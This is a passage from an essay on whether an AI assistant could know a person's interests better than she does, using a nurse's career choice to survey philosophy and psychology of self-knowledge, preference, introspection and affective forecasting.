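If the nurse has no children, two years of her messages contain no record of what being a parent is like for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that she can't work it out herself either. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the physics and biology of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Until then, she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, so she can't put a value on the experience.

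Paul thinks having a first child is similar. It teaches the parent something that only the experience can teach, and for many people it also changes what they care about. So the nurse lacks a number that the expected-value calculation needs. As Paul (2015) restates it in *Transformative Choice*, the argument is only that people can't decide rationally about parenthood if they decide based on what they think it would be like for them.

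An obvious remedy is to ask parents. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. According to *Expecting the Unexpected*, new experiences are similar enough to familiar ones to give us partial knowledge of them, and this is often enough to estimate how much we would like them. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, adds that raising a child uses many capacities a person has already used, and that parents who resemble the chooser can report on the rest. She grants that the chooser must allow for unreliable reports, since people may see an experience differently once they have had it. In some experiments, a stranger's report predicted a person's enjoyment better than the person's own imagination did.

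Chang concludes that people can usually give such an experience at least a rough value. They can be sure, for instance, that having a child is better than being boiled in hot oil. But that comparison doesn't help anyone decide whether to have children. The nurse needs an estimate precise enough to rank two lives that might both go well.

According to Villiger, Paul objects that relying on testimony alienates the chooser in two ways. The reports give the value of parenthood for an average member of some group, so the nurse would be acting on values that aren't her own. Relying on them would also leave her a stranger to the person she might become. These are objections to making the choice this way, but they don't show that the forecast would be wrong, which is what matters for a question about knowledge.

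Villiger also argues that an assistant's predictions about parenthood would have to rely on data from other people. If the assistant notices that the nurse watches a great many videos of babies, it still needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of these videos enjoy parenthood more. Patterns in her own past can't supply that generalisation, because they aren't about parenthood. Villiger seems right about where the evidence comes from, but evidence about other people can still be good evidence, and anaesthetists rely on it for every patient who has never been anaesthetised before.

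A more serious difficulty is that different people's utilities have no common scale. Suppose a colleague rates a week of flu at 20, a free weekend at 60 and her first year as a parent at 50, while the nurse rates the flu at 0 and the weekend at 100. If the flu is equally bad and the weekend equally good for both women, 40 points on the colleague's scale equal 100 on the nurse's, and parenthood comes out at (50 − 20) × 2.5 = 75 for the nurse. If the colleague minds flu less than the nurse does, the 75 is wrong. Villiger thinks no such shared reference points exist. Asking people whether they "rather liked" or "extremely liked" something avoids the arithmetic, but it works only if everyone means the same thing by those words.

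As with the person who would regret either marrying or staying single, even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle whether the nurse's present or later preferences should count for more. Villiger says AI can't answer this because it is a question about what ought to count. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same problem in policies that aim to make people better off by their own judgment. That test may give no unique answer in life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. They allow that some other measure of welfare might settle the choice. A hedonist, for instance, can still ask which life would contain more pleasure.

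### Answers that the question produces

There may also be no ranking of the options to discover when a choice is small. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

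Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73%) gave the riskier bet the higher price in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one. The pattern reappeared when Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the test with gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

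Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a risky one, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the risky one at $5. By her own prices, she chose the less valuable bet. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the dollar amounts when they name a price. On this view, she had no ranking of the bets before anyone asked, and formed one each time based on what the question drew her attention to. If so, a model that predicted both answers perfectly would have learnt how people respond to two kinds of question, and there would be no further preference of hers for it to know.

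The result is limited because the bets were closely matched. Few people would need to invent a preference between a 99% and a 10% chance of winning $4. The result also concerns only preferences. There was always a fact about which bet paid more on average, and someone who cared only about that could have looked it up.

### Choosing who to be

The ethicist Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, grants that AI profiles may come to describe people's values and traits more accurately than the people themselves can. But she objects to the idea that who we are and what we should do with our lives are already there to be found. Following existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, she holds that we partly create ourselves through what we do, within limits set by facts such as where we were born and what we said yesterday.

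As an argument about knowledge, this depends on how tight the limits are. If the nurse's body can't adjust to night shifts, she can't decide to be someone who thrives on them, and an assistant with her sleep data may detect that before she does. Parity shows more clearly where there is room to choose. When the facts about the two jobs don't favour either, staying can make the nurse into someone whose life is about the ward. Leuenberger's conclusion is mainly moral. She thinks that people who blindly follow an AI give up responsibility for who they are, and that could be true even if the AI was right.

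She also raises a problem of evidence. A system that shows people what it expects them to like may gradually change their tastes to match its predictions. Villiger describes the same effect in film recommendations. People tend to like what they see repeatedly, so a service can improve its accuracy by changing its viewers' tastes. If the assistant shows the nurse office vacancies every morning for a year and she ends up content at a desk, its forecast has come true, but nobody could tell from this whether desk work suited her all along or the vacancies changed what she wanted.

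Most choices in a day are of none of these kinds. There is usually a correct answer about which bus is quicker or which phone contract costs less for the calls a person makes, and an AI could easily know it before the person does. Villiger thinks parity typically arises in life-altering choices, while *Hard Choices* holds that it can arise anywhere, including in choices of dessert, hairstyle or toaster. Even if it can, little is at stake when two toasters are on a par. But the bolder versions of the claim that an AI could know better are about larger choices. Leuenberger cites the historian Yuval Harari's prediction that it will become rational to accept the partners, jobs and homes that AI suggests, and those are the choices in which a ranking is most likely to be missing. Large choices still include ordinary questions with answers, such as whether the nurse would sleep better in the office.

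### Asking again

Before scoring anyone, an evaluator can check whether the nurse has a stable answer. The evaluator asks her which job would be better for her, then asks again some weeks later so that she isn't just repeating what she remembers saying. Each time, the evaluator words the question in several ways that ought to get the same answer, such as which job she would choose, which she would turn down, and how much extra pay would make her switch. The evaluator asks about pay because the gamblers gave inconsistent answers when asked about prices.

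Two matching answers are weak evidence, because someone who tossed a coin each time would match half the time. If the question is asked in three wordings on each of two occasions, a coin-tosser would give six identical answers only once in 32 attempts on average (2 × ½⁶).

If the nurse says the jobs are equally good, slightly improving one of them can help test whether she is indifferent or drifting. Villiger showed that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two. If she was indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year should make her prefer the improved job. If it doesn't, the jobs may be on a par or she may lack information. A two-week trial in the office, or a talk with former colleagues who have moved, may then produce a ranking. If neither does, parity becomes more likely.

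| What the evaluator finds | Likely explanation | What an assistant might still know better |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer every time | A settled preference, or a commitment she has already made | Whether the job she prefers is good for her |
| The answer changes with the wording | The question is producing the answer | What each job would do to her sleep, income and friendships |
| The answer changes between dates but not between wordings | Her mood, her information or her preferences have changed | What changed, and which answer tends to return |
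| No preference, even after a small improvement | Parity, or missing information | Any missing facts, or that neither job is better |
| People like her are glad of their choice whichever way they went | The choice shapes the preferences that later judge it | What each life would be like |

A stable answer may still be mistaken, as when Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, asks for milk every time. Even if the nurse's answers are unstable, there may be a fact about her interests under some standards. Her mood ratings over a year might clearly favour one job while her opinion changes with each questionnaire, and a hedonist would then say that the assistant's forecast could be right and hers wrong. But if the standard is based on her own ranking and her six answers change with the wording, the evaluator has no ranking to score against and should leave that question out of the comparison.

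## Listing what a person knows about themselves first-hand

Once an evaluator has a question that has an answer, they need to find out how much of the answer the nurse already knows. If she says she is tired of the ward, her colleagues will believe her, and it would be odd for them to ask for evidence. Philosophers call this first-person authority, the presumption that a person's sincere report of their own state of mind is right. Almost all its defenders grant that such reports are sometimes wrong. They disagree about where the presumption comes from, and their answers have different implications for an outsider with a lot of data.

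### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that people have access to their own minds that nobody else has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes two versions. On one, the acquaintance view associated with Bertrand Russell, a person knows her headache directly. She infers from the wet pavement that it rained last night, but she doesn't infer the headache from anything, and if her head seems to hurt, it does. An outsider can't know the headache this way, however much data they have. But the view is most plausible for sensations. A want or a belief is partly a tendency to act and react in certain ways over months, and a person can't observe all of that in one moment. William James raised the further difficulty that people have to classify a state as well as feel it. The nurse might vividly feel dread and call it tiredness.

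The other version compares introspection to perception. Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and the philosopher David Armstrong described a scanning process that takes in a mental state and produces a representation of it. Armstrong thought each person's scanner only happens to be limited to her own mind, and that one linked to somebody else's mind would give direct awareness of that person's thoughts. On this view the nurse is like the owner of the only thermometer in the room. People trust her reading because it is fairly reliable and they have no other, but a reading from a better instrument could override it. Two years of messages and sleep records contain what her states of mind led her to write and do, so they don't detect those states directly as a scanner would.

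Gilbert Ryle denied that people have special access to their own minds. He thought we know ourselves as we know other people, by observation, and do it better only because we are always present. If he was right, an assistant with a long record of a person could rival her self-knowledge, and the main evidence it would lack is her silent talk to herself.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that Ryle was denying something obvious, and that positing a special way of knowing only restates what needs explaining. His own explanation, in the essay *First Person Authority*, begins with speech. Suppose he says "Wagner died happy", and he and his listener both know that he holds the sentence true and knows what he means by it. Then he knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because the listener still has to work out what the words mean.

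This relies on a presumption that speakers generally know what they mean, which Davidson defends with a thought experiment. Two people with no common language must learn to communicate. The listener can only observe which sounds the speaker makes in which circumstances. If the speaker uses the sounds consistently, they mean what he uses them to mean, and it makes no sense to wonder whether he is generally misusing his own words. A listener who dropped the presumption could not interpret him.

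An assistant that learnt about the nurse from her messages is in the listener's position. It can't use those messages to show that she is wrong about most of her attitudes, because it had to assume she was right about most of them to understand her. It can still show that she is wrong about particular ones. Davidson accepts that other people's evidence can overthrow a self-judgement, though he adds that a person never loses her special claim to be right about her attitudes, whereas an unreliable eyewitness does lose his standing. One weakness is that the argument infers "she knows what she means" from "she doesn't misuse her words", which might be true of a speaker with little insight. The argument is also less effective against sleep records, because reading them doesn't require interpreting her words.

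In *Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2001) objects that the "inner eye" turns a person into a spectator of her own mind. Like other philosophers, he builds on Gareth Evans's observation that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, not about yourself. For Moran, stating a belief or an intention is partly making up one's mind, which involves a "stance of agency" that an expert witness lacks. If someone asks the nurse whether she intends to leave and she replies that her assistant puts the chance at 85%, she has made a forecast about herself but has not said what she intends.

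An outsider could predict all the nurse's decisions without refuting Moran, because she would still be the one making them. His account covers attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, and largely sets sensations aside. He also allows that a person's judgement about themselves, made without evidence, may be less reliable than an observer's. Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that thinking a question through can produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one. If the nurse considers her job this evening and announces that she wants to leave, she settles what she wants now, but her messages from last month may be better evidence of what she wanted then.

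### Two sceptics

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that introspective reports are reliable even about the present. He suspects that our judgements about the world largely drive our judgements about our own experience and are more secure. In 2007 he and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt published a study that used experience sampling, in which a beeper sounds at random moments and the person notes what was in her mind just before. After they examined the reports together in detail, Hurlburt was still optimistic about introspection and Schwitzgebel was still sceptical.

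A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers first matched scans to what people said they felt. Alvin Goldman calls this the problem of calibration, and it weakens both sides of a dispute between a nurse and her AI assistant over whether she is tired. She can't prove that her reports of fatigue are accurate, but the assistant can infer fatigue from how slowly she types only because somebody established that link using people's reports of being tired. If she gives her settled answer nine times in ten, the assistant might correct the occasional slip. But it has no independent ground for saying that people are usually wrong about whether they are tired.

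Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds through the same "mindreading" system that evolved for understanding others, not through a separate faculty for self-knowledge. He thinks this system works from sensory information, including inner speech and mental images. Krista Lawlor, who holds a related view, describes a woman called Katherine who stands by her son's crib and finds the words "have another" in her head. The words might express a longing for a second child or an idle daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that she feels happy, and concludes that she wants another child.

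If people learn what they want this way, the nurse and her assistant are both interpreting, but from different evidence. She has the words in her head and the feeling she gets when she pictures an office desk, and the assistant has two years of what she wrote and did. Which of them interprets better is then an empirical question. Carruthers exempts states that a person can recognise from raw sensation alone. Moran objects that someone who has to infer her own attitudes is estranged from them. That seems true of firm convictions but less true of Katherine, whose desire was unclear until she tested it.

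### People who misreport why they chose

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The leftmost pair was chosen by 12% of them, the next by 17%, the third by 31% and the rightmost by 40%, where chance would give about 25% each. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the stockings, and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

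In another study, people memorised pairs of words and later named a detergent. Those who had learnt "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across several such items, the word pairs raised the share of people who gave the target answer from about 10% to about 20%. People explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also covered in the review, students read a woman's job application file, rated her on several qualities, and said how much each fact had influenced them. The researchers varied the facts between students so that they could measure the real influences. Other students, who never saw the file, guessed how much such facts would sway a person's judgement. Their guesses closely matched the raters' reports, but neither reflected the real influences well, except in ratings of the woman's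 intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with common-sense theories about what usually causes such choices. If the nurse says a bad week made her want to leave, she may be applying the same theory a stranger would.

These experiments tested people's beliefs about causes, so they give no reason to doubt a shopper who reports that she likes the fourth pair. Wilson also later conceded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people have privileged access to causes that lie in the conscious self.

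The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experimenters discover an influence by comparing groups, whereas a participant sees only her own case. In the stocking study, about 40% of shoppers took the right-hand pair, but about 25% would have taken it anyway. If the display only drew extra people to that pair, then of every 40 shoppers who took it and denied that position had influenced them, 25 were correct. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that shoppers may have looked from left to right and kept the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. In that case, the immediate cause was the order of comparison, but the researchers asked about position.

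### Choices that people did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to avoid the problem of group averages. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected face instead.

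Participants noticed at once in only 46 of the 354 rounds where their choice was switched (13%). The figure rose to about a quarter after including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they had not made. One participant praised the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. They called the effect choice blindness.

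The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons that played no part in their choice. They may still have had a preference, since a person can slightly prefer one face and forget it a few seconds later. Some participants may also have been too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, and very little depended on the choice.

Later versions address some of this. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. Jars with a lid at each end let the researchers then give shoppers the one they had turned down as if it were their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with very different flavours, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they missed about half. In a 2012 study of moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements on a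 questionnaire that 160 people had just filled in, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view.

When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, participants noticed 33% of the switches without help and 80% after an interviewer took them slowly back through the moment of choosing. So part of the blindness comes from how little attention people usually pay to their choices, and careful questioning can reduce it.

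Johansson, Hall and colleagues also found, in 2014, that people who had accepted a switched face as their own choice were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. An assistant with a log of the shifts the nurse asked for can correct her memory of what she chose. But if it wrongly tells her that she has always preferred office work, and she accepts this, her next answer may be sincere and still result from the mistake. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the assistant had discovered a preference she already had.

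### What friends see better

Friends provide another comparison, because they have watched a person from outside for years. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire describes her model, which predicts that people judge their own inner traits, such as anxiety, better than others do. It also predicts that others are better at judging very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to see those clearly in themselves.

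In Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person* (2010), 165 participants were rated by themselves, by friends and by people they had just met. Participants filled in a form covering 40 traits (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, 2010). Vazire needed a criterion that didn't come from the participants or their friends, so she measured behaviour in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, she had participants give a speech on what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern experimenter, who said that experts would evaluate it. Coders then counted nervous hand and mouth movements on video.

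| Kind of trait | Examples | Whose ratings came closer to the laboratory measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person's own |
| Outward and fairly neutral | Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference |
| Desirable or undesirable | Intelligence, creativity | Friends' |

The result for anxiety is impressive because it was measured by visible movements, which might be expected to favour the friends. Vanity does not explain the result in the last row, since friends rated the participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves. The people whom friends rated highest did score highest, so in the terms used earlier for the nurse's forecasts, the friends' ratings had an error in level but a good correlation. Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings of these traits had almost no relationship to reality.

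Other studies differ slightly on what people know better about themselves than others do. Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* compared ratings by people and those close to them with four days of everyday behaviour captured by a small recorder. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, but people knew better how much they argued, and others knew better how often they went to class. An earlier study by Kolar and colleagues, described in W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, found acquaintances more accurate in nearly every comparison, including on the feeling of being cheated and victimised by life, which sounds like an inner trait. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments using a naturalistic behavioral criterion*, recorded 87 people over two days and found only modest effects.

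The pattern is mixed for abilities. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) tested 233 people aged 14 and 215 aged 18. Participants and their peers both judged the participants' numerical ability and creativity with some accuracy, which goes against Vazire's finding on creativity. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers judged verbal intelligence accurately. *Believing in one's abilities*, which summarises this work and its follow-ups, reports that people mostly knew more than others did about their own ability to deal with themselves and with other people.

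The nurse's word is therefore good evidence of how anxious she is on nights, but weaker evidence of how good she is at her job, which the ward sister may know better. These studies compare people with their friends, so they don't show how well software would do. They also concern traits, and a person who is wrong about how creative she is may still be right about whether she should change jobs.

### From a state of mind to an interest

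"Leaving would be good for me" contains several more claims than "I am tired of this work," though the two can sound alike. Davidson shows how to separate the claims in such statements. For a man to have noticed that a house is on fire, the house must be on fire, he must believe it is, and the fire must have caused his belief in the right way. He has special authority about his belief, none about the fire, and mixed authority about the causal link between them.

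The nurse can say that she is tired of the ward, just as an angry man can say whom he is angry with. But like Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, she may not be able to tell that a physical problem, such as an iron deficiency, is making every shift exhausting. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were wrong about this kind of causal link.

She then has to predict that the office would bring relief. Davidson restricts first-person authority to the present tense, and she has only evidence about next year, some of it private. She may know her own habits well, but people make systematic errors when they predict their feelings.

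Last, she has to weigh the relief against losing the ward team. She is the one to say how much she cares about each today, and if Moran is right, she also partly decides it. Whether those weights determine what is good for her again depends on the standard of good.

Suppose the nurse is 95% likely to be right about what she feels, 60% about the cause and 60% about the effect of moving, and treat the three as independent. She gets all three right 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34% of the time. An assistant with rates of 80%, 75% and 70% gets all three right 42% of the time, although it is worse at judging what she feels. If it accepts her report of the feeling and judges the cause and effect itself, it reaches 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 50%. The numbers are invented, and a person can reach a true conclusion from a false premise. But the example shows that her authority about what she feels doesn't extend to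 the conclusion, and that an assistant that ignored her reports would discard its best evidence.

### What remains with the person

| What she knows first-hand | In the nurse's case | How she could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | Her stomach turns when she thinks about tonight's shift | She calls it tiredness when it is dread |
| What an event means to her | A patient's thank-you card matters more to her than her promotion | She misjudges how much the card affected her later choices |
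| A private commitment | She has resolved to stay until two trainees qualify | She has quietly given it up |
| Experience that left no record | A conversation at a bedside at three in the morning | She misremembers it |

Vazire's essay for the National Humanities Center gives similar examples, such as what someone was thinking when he bought a $135 bottle opener, or how he feels when his mother praises him. The receipt for the bottle opener doesn't record what he was thinking. An assistant could see that the nurse kept the card on her desk and infer that it matters, but it would have to guess what it means to her. It might mean that she is good at the job or that she owes something to a patient who died, and whether she should leave would depend partly on which.

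A commitment is different because the nurse can change it. Chang's point about jobs that are on a par applies here. If she has committed herself to the two trainees, an evaluator who doesn't know this will leave out a reason that her commitment created.

The nurse can tell the assistant all of this, and then it is in the record. So part of her advantage is what nobody has asked her about. One of the commenters on Vazire's essay notes that people can usually say what they are thinking if prompted but don't monitor it as they go. For example, someone who cancels a party will blame the rain, not his belief that it would rain. An evaluator should therefore ask the nurse specific questions before she sees the assistant's forecast, since the choice-blindness studies suggest that people may adopt an answer they are given.

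Unrecorded experience can also make the record misleading. Suppose the nurse works 100 shifts, 30 of them bad, and texts her sister after 20 of the bad ones and 7 of the good ones. Of the 27 messages the assistant reads, 20 (74%) describe a bad shift, though only 30% of her shifts were bad. Ten years of messages in the same pattern would only make the assistant more confident in the 74%. Her own memory may be skewed as well, since bad shifts are easier to recall. The evaluator could ask her to rate a random sample of shifts as each one ends, which would give her and the assistant a record that doesn't depend on when she felt like writing.

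## Measuring how well people predict their own feelings

The nurse can judge well how tired she is tonight, but to choose between the ward and the office she needs to predict how she will feel next spring. Psychologists call this kind of prediction an affective forecast. If her interests depend on her feelings, an assistant knows them better than she does only if its forecasts are more accurate than hers, so an evaluator has to measure how accurate people's own forecasts are. People have a reputation for predicting their feelings poorly, but later research only partly supports it.

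In their review *Affective Forecasting* (2003), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert distinguish between predicting whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, how intense it will be and how long it will last. People seldom get the first wrong. They know, for example, that wearing a down coat on a hot day will be uncomfortable. Most of the known errors concern intensity and duration.

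### Too strong and too long

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. They attribute it partly to focalism, which means underestimating how much other events will influence one's thoughts and feelings. They add that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, especially when it is bad.

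When the nurse imagines leaving, she pictures her first evening without the ward team, but not the new colleagues, the burst pipe or her sister's wedding, which will take up much of her attention. She also doesn't foresee that within a few months she will have settled on an explanation of why she left, and that leaving will hurt less. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar mistake among college football fans, who overestimated how much wins and losses would affect their feelings. They overestimated less after researchers had them think about other things likely to occupy them after the game.

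Exaggeration alone need not lead to a bad choice. Suppose that giving up nights would raise the nurse's average mood by 2 points and losing the team would lower it by 3, so the office would leave her 1 point worse off. If she doubles both effects, she expects a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, and still chooses correctly. But if she focuses on nights, she may expect a gain of 5 from giving them up and a loss of 3 from losing the team, and wrongly conclude that she will be 2 points better off.

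### A dispute over the question

In a typical forecasting experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and to predict how happy they will be in general some days later. When the time comes, the researchers ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just imagined a defeat may misread the first question as asking how they will feel when they think about the defeat.

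People's everyday moods can differ greatly from their feelings about a particular event. In one study, people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their everyday moods were no different from before, but when researchers asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

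To test the idea, Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain, three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and others predicted how happy they would feel about the result. Students accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the result. They overestimated only when they had predicted their general happiness and later reported it with no mention of the election. A study of exam grades showed the same pattern, and clearer wording reduced the overestimate.

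Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those they included. Levine and colleagues answered that the usual procedure hides features of emotion that people can predict.

Other data from the same election are evidence against the claim that people are accurate about the event itself. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, asked 73 McCain supporters how happy they would be about an Obama victory one week later, on a scale from 1 to 9. On average, the supporters predicted 1.89 and later reported 2.73. Both questions were about the result, so misreading the question can't easily explain the gap. But the forecasts were already close to the bottom of the scale, so reported happiness had much more room to be above them than below.

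Levine's team also didn't test how long people expect feelings to last, so their criticism doesn't apply to errors about duration. For a hedonist, the nurse's general mood matters more than how she feels when she thinks about having left, because she will spend most hours thinking about something else. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, although they disagree about the size of the error.

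### Ordinary days

Elections and tenure decisions are rare, and people may do better with ordinary days. The nurse's forecasts were 3 points too high every month but still predicted the trend perfectly, so the size of the misses and the correlation have to be judged separately. *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis of 16 studies with 1,074 participants. The forecasts were better at predicting each person's position in the group than at predicting the group's average feeling. If one student expects to be more upset by a failed exam than another does, she probably will be. But this doesn't show that she can rank two jobs for herself, because that means comparing her own feelings about each job, not comparing her feelings with someone else's.

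*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy within people. For a week, 209 adults used their phones up to nine times a day to rate eight feelings, such as peaceful, excited, sad and anxious, from 0 to 100. Each evening they rated that day as a whole and predicted their feelings for the next day.

| Forecast | Compared with feelings recorded at the time | Compared with feelings recalled afterwards |
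|---|---|---|
| Positive mood tomorrow | 3 points too high | 2 points too high |
| Negative mood tomorrow | 6 points too high | No clear error |
| Positive mood next week | 3 points too high | No clear error |
| Negative mood next week | 16 points too high | 8 points too high |

The errors for the next day are small, but the error for negative mood over a week is not. The size of an error also depends on whether forecasts are compared with remembered feelings or with feelings rated in the moment. Forecasts match remembered feelings better, and Moeck and colleagues suggest that people draw on memory both to forecast their feelings and to recall them. Using only end-of-day ratings will therefore overstate the nurse's accuracy, while using momentary ratings will favour an assistant trained on them.

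People could also tell to some extent which days would be better or worse than usual. When someone forecast a positive mood 10 points above her usual level, her mood the next day was about 3 points above it. Given the spread of the ratings, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between a person's forecasts and her actual mood, so her forecasts would account for only about a tenth of the daily variation in her mood.

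The published figures also give a rough idea of how hard it would be to predict her mood better than she does. The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. By that measure, her own forecasts of tomorrow's positive mood are off by about 14 points, while predicting her average mood every day would be off by about 11.5. Her forecasts do worse because they vary as much as her actual mood but follow it only loosely. A prediction about a third of the way from her average to her forecast would be off by about 11. These estimates assume that her average is known in advance. Even so, they suggest that a very simple model could make smaller errors than she does, and that the best simple forecast would still use hers.

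In a second study, 69 students and alumni named, each morning for two weeks, the thing they least looked forward to that day. They predicted how it would make them feel on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated how it had felt that evening. They slightly overestimated their negative feelings, by 0.16 points, and overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice that. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between predictions and ratings, higher than for predictions of the next day's general mood, perhaps because people were predicting their reaction to a particular event only hours away. A 2020 study of scheduled everyday tasks, *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?*, found similar results. Around half or more of the forecasts, depending on the feeling, were within half a scale point of what people later reported.

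People can also underestimate how pleasant something will be. Yang, Conner and Sheeran (2025), in *Foreseeing versus feeling*, followed 857 people for three months and asked about eight health behaviours, including exercise, flossing and eating less red meat. On average, participants expected to rate the behaviours' pleasantness 3.26 out of 5 and later rated it 3.50. They underestimated in 43% of cases, overestimated in 31% and were exactly right in 26%. Two random picks from five answers would match 20% of the time, so 26% is poor, though even a one-point miss counts as an error.

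About three in ten of the original participants didn't complete the second survey. Yang and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, though results were similar among people who completed both surveys. The study measured what people remembered after three months, not what they felt while flossing. People who forecast more accurately kept up the behaviours more. Accurate expectations may have helped them, or they may have forecast well because they already had the habit.

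### Asking someone who has been there

In one experiment in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), undergraduate women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some read the man's profile and saw his photograph. Others learned only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him, and their predictions were more accurate. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel about negative feedback on their personality from a peer. Those who knew only how one stranger had felt on receiving the feedback predicted more accurately than those who had read all of it.

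Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that asking a stranger made people "30 to 60 percent more likely to accurately predict" their experience. That figure doesn't show how large either group's errors were. The samples were small, with 25 women in the speed-date analysis and 88 people in the feedback experiment. TIME reports that 33 women went on the dates. The other eight probably supplied the first ratings.

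National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* quotes Gilbert as saying that another person's experience is informative because people largely agree about what is pleasant, and neighbours agree even more. A simple model shows when relying on a stranger's experience should work. Suppose a woman's enjoyment of a date is the sum of a shared part, which depends on the man, and a personal part, which varies between women by about 10 points. If she predicts her enjoyment by copying one stranger's rating, the shared part cancels out and her error is the difference between their personal parts, typically √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. Imagining the date herself is more accurate only if her typical error is then below 14 points. If she copies the average rating of 25 strangers, the typical error falls to √(10² + 10²/25) ≈ 10.2 points.

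Data about other people can't reduce the error below 10 in this example, because the remaining error comes from what is particular to her. Their advantage also shrinks as people's tastes differ more. Women at one university on the same five-minute date are an easy case, but two nurses may differ widely in how much they enjoy the same office.

Gilbert's group has since published follow-ups, including a 2015 article listed on Harvard University's page of his papers. According to its title, asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. A question that matters more in practice is whether people still use others' ratings when they also know something about the event, as they usually do outside a laboratory. Walsh and Ayton (2009) studied this in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*.

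In Walsh and Ayton's first study, 591 people imagined having kidney disease for a year and predicted how happy they would be. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their current happiness at 6.8 on average, while ten patients had rated theirs at 6.5. Participants who saw only the patients' rating gave forecasts significantly below 6.5, but closer to it than the forecasts of those who read only a description of dialysis. Participants who had both were in between. In later studies, participants' forecasts were less extreme than the ratings they saw, whether those were high or low, even when they knew of no symptoms that could justify the difference. Participants also discounted an average from 1,000 patients as much as an average from 10. Some caution about ten patients is sensible, but participants should have been less cautious about 1,000.

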